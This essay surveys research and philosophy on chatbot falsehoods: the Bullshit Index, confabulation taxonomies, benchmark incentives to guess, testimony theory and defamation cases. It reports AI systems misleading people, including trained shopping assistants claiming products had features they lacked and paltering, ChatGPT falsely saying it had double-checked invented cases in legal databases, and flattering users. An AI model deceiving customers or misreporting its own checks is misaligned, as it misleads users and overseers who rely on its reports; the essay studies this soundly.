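*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats indifference to truth as something that varies and can be measured. On this view, a false output may be an honest mistake, if the model has the facts wrong and its claims follow its beliefs. It is bullshit if the claims don't depend on what the model believes.

To estimate a belief, they put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability *p* that it gives to the statement being true. They then compare *p* with the model's explicit claim, which counts as 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The *Bullshit Index* is

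BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the average *p* for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the *p* values, and *q* is the proportion of statements it claims are true. The quantity *r* is a correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

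| Statements it claims are true | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the model is sincere. In the second, it lies systematically and gets the same low score. This fits Frankfurt's view that a liar's words depend on the truth as much as an honest person's do. In the third row, the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

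Liang and colleagues used the index to study training on human ratings. They gave small Llama models the role of a shopping assistant in 3,600 scenarios. The customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's information said that the cheapest product had it, said that it lacked it, or didn't mention it. They compared the models before and after training that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, these are the rates at which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

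| What the assistant's information said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The models' multiple-choice answers changed much less than their claims, so the training seems to have affected what they told customers more than what they represented as true. When the assistant had been told that a product lacked the feature but said it had it, "lying" may be a better word than "bullshit", if models have beliefs.

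The same training increased *paltering*, which is misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. Paltering also became more harmful, lowering the study's measure of how good the customer's purchase was by an estimated 0.89, up from 0.49. Paltering would not count as hallucination on a definition that requires falsehood. The experiment shows what can happen when training rewards immediate satisfaction, though companies usually reward other things too, including accuracy.

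The index captures part of Frankfurt's idea. Unlike the label "soft bullshit", it separates indifference to truth from lying and from honest error. But it doesn't test whether a model misrepresents what it is up to, which Frankfurt thought essential. It also depends on treating a multiple-choice answer as a belief, though that answer is itself an output.

The last row of the first table shows another difficulty. That model claims a statement is true unless it is nearly certain the statement is false. Its claims follow strictly from its beliefs, yet it scores 0.35. A rise in the index may therefore come partly from a lower standard for making claims. A salesman with such a standard is reckless but still pays attention to the truth.

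### Confabulation

Doctors use "confabulation" for false stories that some patients tell after brain damage, usually to fill gaps in memory. The patients don't intend to deceive anyone. The term seems to suit a chatbot that supplies a date when it has none, and unlike "hallucination", it doesn't suggest that the chatbot perceived something.

The comparison with clinical confabulation has limits. A patient who describes a holiday that never happened has real experiences to misremember, and generally believes the story. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds the comparison useful for both fields but says that chatbots' errors only "superficially resemble" the clinical ones. The condition "without intending to deceive" is also trivially true of a chatbot if it has no intentions at all.

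AI researchers have given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* explains that Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, so that asking the same question again may produce a different answer. Kim and colleagues use it for questions that a model gets wrong however they are worded. A model that always dates Waterloo to 1816 is confabulating in Kim's sense but not in Farquhar's. The three birthdays DeepSeek gave fit Farquhar's definition, and they would fit Kim's too if no rewording produced the right date.

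### Asking the question another way

Kim and colleagues contrast confabulations with *semantic illusions*, a term from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They have the knowledge and fail to use it. Kim and colleagues look for similar failures in models by rewording a question without adding hints, varying the instructions, and changing how randomly the software picks words. They then sort each question that the model originally got wrong:

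- It is a semantic illusion if any version produces the right answer.
- It is an *expressed uncertainty* if no version does, but the model admits uncertainty in at least one.
- It is a confabulation if every version produces a confident wrong answer.

They apply the word "hallucination" only to semantic illusions and confabulations. About ten rewordings of a question were enough for fairly stable labels. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with factual questions, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When an added instruction invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So for most of the questions that had seemed to produce only confident errors, the models admitted uncertainty at least once when given permission.

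The rules have some odd results. If a chatbot answers the original question with a confident falsehood but says "I don't know" to one reworded version, the question counts as expressed uncertainty. Yet a user who asked only the original question would have received the confident falsehood that Kim and colleagues want to call a hallucination.

Luck can also make missing knowledge look like knowledge that the model failed to use. A model that guesses at random among twenty cities has a 40% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten attempts. Gemma answered the typical semantic illusion correctly in only 17% of rewordings, and Llama in 13%. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and a stricter test would require the model to answer correctly more often than it would by guessing.

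The categories are still useful because existing remedies work differently on them. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. Without the "I don't know" instruction, the seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, which suggests that they often failed to supply the missing fact.

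The seven methods also gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which aren't hallucinations under Kim's definition. A method can therefore score well overall by flagging answers that already contain a warning. With the instruction in place, the seven methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. Signs of uncertainty inside the model revealed confabulations better than any in the wording of the answer.

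### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two steps. The first concerns training to predict text. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. A model that has learned that "was born on" usually comes before a date will tend to produce one. If it has no information about the person, the date is probably wrong, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are.

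They make this precise by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and telling valid statements from errors. Roughly,

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in telling apart

The full formula subtracts two terms. The first is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, and the second is small when the model's probabilities are suitably *calibrated*, meaning roughly that they match how often things turn out true. For birthdays missing from the training text, a model can tell valid statements from errors no better than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time. The formula therefore predicts that nearly all such birthdays the model states will be wrong.

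The same reasoning applies to facts that the training text mentions only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model with no further training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many others she hasn't seen yet. Similarly, if a text mentions many facts only once, it probably leaves out many others.

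This does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. One proof shows that every language model must give wrong outputs for infinitely many inputs. However, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that enough good training data can make the chance of meeting such an input as small as you like.

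Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain invented citations very well either. Authors and publishers repeat the titles of published works in many places, yet models often make up references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

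The second step explains why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing, and any chance above zero makes guessing better than saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and saying "I don't know" is better.

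| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 30% | Score for "I don't know" | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 0 | 90% |

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly and has a 30% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. The model that always guesses will get about 72 right and 28 wrong, while the one that abstains on those 40 will get 60 right and none wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts the guesser first. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser scores about 44 and the other model 60.

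Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". In a later experiment on 4,326 factual questions, they had models answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two responses disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have rejected the method. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models tested, whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

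This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much those tests contribute to hallucination in released chatbots. It also explains the guessing better than the confident tone. If a grader accepts "probably 15 June" as correct, the hedged answer scores as well as the confident one. Training on human ratings may explain more of the tone, since the shopping assistants in Liang's study earned higher satisfaction by making claims they had no information to support.

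A user who asks a chatbot for someone's birthday usually doesn't know that the answer may be a guess.

### How a model registers a familiar name

Models appear to register whether they have information about a name. *Do I Know This Entity?*, a 2025 study by Javier Ferrando and colleagues that Kim and colleagues cite, found activation patterns that distinguished names a model could recall facts about from names it couldn't. The names included those of athletes and films. When the researchers strengthened the "known" pattern, the model invented details about unfamiliar names, and when they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, it declined to answer questions about familiar ones.

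Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declined to answer questions about people. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activated features that suppressed this default, while the made-up name Michael Batkin did not. When the researchers activated those features for Batkin, the model named a sport he supposedly played.

The model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it recognised his name strongly enough to suppress its default refusal to answer, but lacked the information it needed. A similar failure might produce false citations under the names of real scholars.

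These signals bear on whether a hallucination is a lie, bullshit or an honest error. If a model classifies a name as unknown but supplies a birthday anyway, it has something like a representation of its own ignorance that the output doesn't reflect. If it wrongly classifies the name as known, the output resembles an honest mistake. The output could be identical in both cases, so readers can't tell from the text alone which description is right.

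### Which part of the output fails

Lying, bullshit and confabulation describe a speaker's relation to the truth. They don't identify what is wrong with the sentence, which a reader needs to know to correct it. One output can also fail in several ways, as when ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it was reading every word. The statement was apparently false, it presupposed access to essays that had never reached the model, and it showed no sign of doubt.

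| What fails | Example | What is wrong | Could the sentence still be true? | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | "In *Harlow v. Pennant Shipping*, the court held that..." | The name stands for no case | No | Withdrawing the citation, since changing the ruling would not help |
| Truth | "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." | The name refers to Peano, who did not prove this | No | Replacing "Peano" with "Gödel" |
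| Presupposition | "The lungs are clear", when nobody sent an X-ray | The answer takes for granted an X-ray that the system never received | Yes, by luck | Getting the X-ray and producing a new answer |
| Force or confidence | "Kalai's birthday is 15 June", as a guess | The wording presents a guess as information | In general yes, by luck, though this date is wrong | Saying that it is a guess, or "I don't know" |
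| Ability to perform | "I'll remind you tomorrow", with no scheduler | Nothing in the system can carry out the promise | Only if someone supplies the means | Scheduling the reminder or withdrawing the promise |

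## What a reader may take from an output

People often believe a chatbot's answer without checking it, as they believe much of what other people tell them. Patients rarely verify what their doctors tell them, and travellers rarely verify the times on a departure board. Philosophers describe two ways it can be reasonable to believe something without checking, and they disagree about which, if either, applies to chatbots.

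### Taking someone's word and reading an instrument

*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) gives the example of a student who tells a teacher he is from Vermont. The teacher believes him, taking for granted that the student knows where he is from and is sincere. Philosophers call this way of learning *testimony*.

It is reasonable to believe that a room is at 26 degrees when a thermometer shows 26, even though the thermometer knows nothing and can't be sincere. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, sets out Ernest Sosa's explanation. The thermometer must be reliable in the situation, and the person reading it must have some basis for assuming this, such as its past performance or what other people say about it.

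A listener can learn from a speaker both by believing what she says and by noticing what her speech reveals. If a friend says in a hoarse voice that she feels fine, you may take her word for it and also notice that she has a cold. Almotahari uses Edward Craig's terms for these two roles, *informant* and *indicator* respectively, and suggests that language models might be indicators, like reliable clocks.

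Sparrow and Flenady use an example of Robert Brandom's to argue that a machine can never be an informant by itself. A trained parrot squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But a person who says "That is red" also commits herself to accepting that the thing is coloured and denying that it is green.

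Sparrow and Flenady compare chatbots' outputs to a parrot's squawks, because nobody can hold a machine responsible for a claim. They accept that ChatGPT can often work out that red things are coloured, but object that it can't stop at a red light. That objection is becoming weaker, since some models now control robots, but the point about responsibility doesn't depend on it.

Sparrow and Flenady hold that an output gives people a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for it. If somebody challenges her, citing the machine may excuse her mistake, but it doesn't justify the claim. She needs grounds for trusting the machine, though she doesn't have to explain how it works. A good record over time can be enough. They think people overlook this requirement because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before people use it.

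This seems too strict for someone working alone. A castaway who finds an old thermometer and tests it in boiling water has good reason to believe its readings, although nobody has told her it works. Sparrow and Flenady could say she vouches for it herself. But then vouching is little more than having the grounds Sosa requires and being willing to answer to other people. That willingness matters mainly when she passes the reading on.

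Iizuka suggests asking how readers treat an output instead of what a chatbot is. A reader who believes exactly what the sentence states treats the chatbot as a testifier, while one who interprets the sentence before believing anything treats it as an instrument. People already interpret clocks this way. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller objected to Sosa's account on the grounds that no clock is perfectly accurate, so nobody could justifiably believe that it is 1:55:06 because a clock shows that time. Iizuka replies that people who look at the clock conclude only that it is about 1:55. Similarly, if a chatbot names pollen as the most likely cause of a cough, a reader may conclude only that people who write about coughs often mention pollen.

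A reader can also accept some outputs and ignore others, and Iizuka uses a simple model to show how much this could help. Let *a* be the proportion of outputs that are true. Let *b* be the probability that the reader judges an output correctly, by accepting it if it is true or ignoring it if it is false. The probability that an output she accepts is true is then

*ab* ÷ [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

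Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 60 are true. A reader who judges correctly 90% of the time accepts 54 true answers and 4 false ones, so 93% of what she accepts is true. If she judges correctly only 60% of the time, she accepts 36 true answers and 16 false ones, and 69% is true. At 50%, her judgment is no better than chance, and only 60% of what she accepts is true. Iizuka doesn't claim that people judge chatbots well enough to filter their answers reliably, and warns that treating a program like a person could make their judgment worse.

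### Checks that people use on other sources

People already have ways of judging what they read online. Magnus discusses five of them and argues that they work badly on chatbots:

| Check | Why it helps with other sources | Why it can fail with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Established sources are right more often than disreputable ones | In Magnus's view, a chatbot models only what people write, not the world they write about |
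| Style | Someone who can write like a physicist usually knows some physics | Models learn the style of experts whether or not the content is right |
| Plausibility | A plausible claim from a sincere speaker may be worth believing | The wording doesn't reliably separate guesses from claims |
| Calibration | A source that is right about what you know is probably right about related things | A chatbot's reliability may run out just where your own knowledge does |
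| Sampling | Several different sources are unlikely to share a mistake | Asking one chatbot repeatedly, or several chatbots, adds little |

Magnus illustrates the problem with calibration using an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. When Magnus asked about it directly, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When Magnus first asked about a better-known related argument, ChatGPT could answer that question well and then give a terrible answer about the thesis. One output attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, even though it is named after James, Rudner and Douglas.

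These examples come from ChatGPT in 2023. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, so a reader can judge the authority of the linked page instead. Magnus asks why anyone who will consult other sources should use a chatbot at all. One reason is that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Stone and Stojnić quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who needed a children's camp for two days when the usual camps were closed. GPT-5 listed almost a dozen, all of them real, and Klein enrolled his children in one.

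Asking a model the same question again is also more useful than Magnus allows. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which was a clear sign that it was guessing. However, repeating the question would not expose a model that always gives the same wrong date.

Asking a chatbot whether its own output is true is a much worse check. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting.

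In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) applies two conditions from the philosophy of testimony to chatbots' statements about themselves. Roughly, a chatbot's words are evidence about its own state only if they refer to that state (*reference*) and the state helped to cause them (*causation*). Šekrst traced chatbots' usual denial that they are conscious through their training. The wording rarely appears in the text that models learn from first, but it is common in the small set of example dialogues that developers use later. The denial is therefore good evidence of what those dialogues contained and much weaker evidence about consciousness. If a chatbot claims to have double-checked something, a reader can at least look for a record of the search.

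### Learning from text that may mean nothing

All this assumes that an output has a meaning for readers to believe or doubt. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that it has one, so they have to explain how people learn from chatbots. They argue that readers supply the meaning. If Sita comes across an ant's trail in the sand that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", she will naturally read it as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it. If pressed, she will agree that the trail means nothing. They call meaning that comes from this kind of pretence *ersatz meaning*.

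People reading each other's words try to work out what the writer intended. On one view, a chatbot has no such intention, so a reader should choose the interpretation she can expect to learn the most from. In an answer about flying mammals, for example, she would take "bat" to mean the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that outputs can't be testimony if they assert nothing. They leave open whether a reader who wrongly thinks a chatbot makes assertions still has good reason to believe its outputs. On the instrument view, the answer seems to depend on what other reasons she has. Someone who thinks a spirit lives in her barometer can still rely on its long record of correct forecasts. But if her only reason for believing the barometer was her trust in the spirit, she has no reason left once she learns there is no spirit.

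Choosing the most useful interpretation also carries a risk. Suppose a chatbot's answer is to take a medicine "biweekly", which can mean twice a week or every two weeks. A patient who half remembers the right schedule will choose the interpretation that fits her memory, and may then count the answer as confirmation of it.

Stone and Stojnić hold that outputs have their ordinary meanings, however they came about. They imagine three chatbots that produce the same conversation. A hidden crowd writes the first one's replies, a simple program assembles the second one's from retrieved passages, and a language model generates the third one's. Stone and Stojnić say the words mean the same in all three cases and critics can judge them by the same standards.

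Stone and Stojnić insist that calling an output meaningful does not endorse it. A meaningful sentence can be false, and even a true one can be bad for the person reading it. Fact-checkers usually leave matters of opinion alone, so they would find nothing to correct in ChatGPT's "It's a stunning piece". Stone and Stojnić think such extravagant praise would be wrong even from a system that had read Guinzburg's essay and could appreciate it. They also criticise ChatGPT's offer to help with her letter, which wasn't false but encouraged her to keep using the product.

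Under both theories, Klein should contact the camp to find out whether it exists and has places. He needs to do this whether the camp's name already referred to it in the output or only did so once he read it that way. If the dates turned out to be wrong, the company's engineers would have to fix the same thing under either theory.

The two theories differ slightly more over "biweekly." For Stone and Stojnić, the earlier conversation may settle which meaning the word has, so the patient could learn what the answer meant by rereading it. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, rereading can only help her choose an interpretation. Neither theory gives her a reason to take the medicine before asking a pharmacist.

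### How people take outputs in practice

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that ordinary conversation with a chatbot works like an exchange of testimony, although some researchers and professionals treat every output as data to verify. Users argue with chatbots, get frustrated when an answer is evasive, and cite outputs in discussions with other people. Companies encourage this by building chatbots that apologise and correct themselves. Arguing with a chatbot is weak evidence for this view, since people also get angry at printers, but citing an output to support a claim is better evidence because people cite experts in a similar way.

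Experiments suggest that people readily describe machines in the terms they use for human speakers. Kneer, in *Can a robot lie?*, asked 399 people about a human and a robot that tried to deceive someone. They were as willing to say that the robot lied, intended to deceive and deserved blame as they were to say this of the human. Most also thought that a speaker can lie by saying something that happens to be true, which suggests that they were judging what the speaker believed, and so were treating the robot as having beliefs. But the study was about a fictional robot and predates ChatGPT, so it shows how people use the word "lie" more than what they think of the chatbots they use.

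For *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, the psychologist Brian Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people about ChatGPT. They rated its capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of everything else they rated except robots. People who see ChatGPT this way might trust a chatbot's facts but doubt that their essays moved it.

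It is less clear how easily such beliefs change. In Brian Stone's study, it made no difference whether a news story described language models in human terms or as computation. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that informational videos did change which mental capacities people attributed to the models, and that the effect replicated in a new group. A video that presents a chatbot as a companion may be more persuasive than a metaphor in a news story.

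People are more divided about trust and responsibility. In Kneer and Loi's *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, about half the participants trusted an AI and a human equally when both had the same abilities. When harm resulted, participants held human agents more responsible than AI agents, but blamed an AI's supervisor more than a human's. This fits Sparrow and Flenady's view that a person should answer for the machine, although the study concerns harm, not false claims.

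Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes an experiment about a driver with an AI assistant. Participants called the assistant a mere tool but still held it partly responsible for what happened, unlike an ordinary navigation instrument. It made no significant difference whether the assistant communicated by speech or touch, so fluent language can't be the only reason people treat machines as responsible.

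The wording of an answer affects whether people believe it. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

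In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which in Iizuka's terms means that the wording improved their filter.

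### What a reasonable reader would believe

Defamation law also depends on how readers take a sentence. Defamation is, roughly, a false statement of fact, made to a third party, that damages someone's reputation. A court must therefore decide whether a reasonable reader would take the words as stating a fact, which it can do without deciding whether a chatbot means anything.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a superior court in Georgia decided in May 2025, began much like Guinzburg's conversation. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had filed. ChatGPT accurately summarised the text he pasted in from the complaint. When he pasted in a link, it first warned that it couldn't open the link, and then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, was accused of embezzling from the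 group.

The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him about the link, OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage, since Riehl neither believed the accusation nor published it.

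The ruling about the reasonable reader depends heavily on what this reader knew. Readers can't work out from a general warning about errors which sentences are wrong. A newspaper that printed "We sometimes make mistakes" at the top of every page would still be presenting its articles as fact. The warning about the link was much more useful, because it concerned the document that ChatGPT then claimed to summarise. The case would have been harder for OpenAI if the reader had received only the general warning and had acted on the accusation.

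The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI summary in Google's search results had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary. If that is right, some readers took the output as fact, though Google could argue that reasonable customers would have checked.

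Other cases have ended without a decision on this question. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and the two sides settled that August. In Germany, the Regional Court of Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction in September 2025 against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had wrongly stated that the campaign group Campact received tax money. Grok had posted this on the social network X, where people could read it without having used the chatbot or seen any warning.

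### Three ways to read "No acute abnormality detected"

Suppose a hospital's computer system displays "No acute abnormality detected" beside a patient's chest X-ray. "Acute" roughly means recent or sudden, so the sentence can be true even if the patient has an old scar or a slowly developing disease. It can also be true if an acute abnormality is present but wasn't detected. A doctor who concludes that the patient's lungs are healthy is inferring more than the sentence means.

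If a radiologist wrote or signed the sentence, the doctor can treat it as testimony. He needs to check who she is and whether she looked at the X-ray or only approved a software-written draft. If she signed the draft without checking it, the patient would have someone to hold responsible, but no further reason to believe that nothing is wrong.

If nobody has signed the sentence, the doctor can still treat it as an instrument reading. Suppose the hospital tested the system on 1,000 emergency patients, of whom 100 had an acute abnormality. The system flagged 90 of these 100 and wrongly flagged 90 of the other 900. It displayed the sentence for the remaining 820 patients and was wrong about 10 of them, or about 1.2%. In a ward where 500 of 1,000 patients have an acute abnormality, the same system would display the sentence for 500 patients and be wrong about 50 of them, or 10%. The doctor needs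 to know how often the system misses an abnormality and whether his patients resemble those in the test. He also has to make sure the system received the right X-ray.

The sentence may also be only a likely continuation of a report. Radiologists write it often, so a language model may produce it at the end of a report whatever the X-ray shows, or without any X-ray. A reader can't tell from the style whether this has happened, because a radiologist would use the same words.

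Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem either. In the test on emergency patients, a program that always displayed the sentence would be right for 900 of the 1,000, as many as the system that examined the X-rays. But it would miss all 100 patients with an acute abnormality. To tell them apart, the hospital has to check whether the output depends on the image, for example by submitting X-rays of healthy and collapsed lungs and some requests with no X-ray at all. If the sentence appears equally often in every case, it carries no information about the patient.
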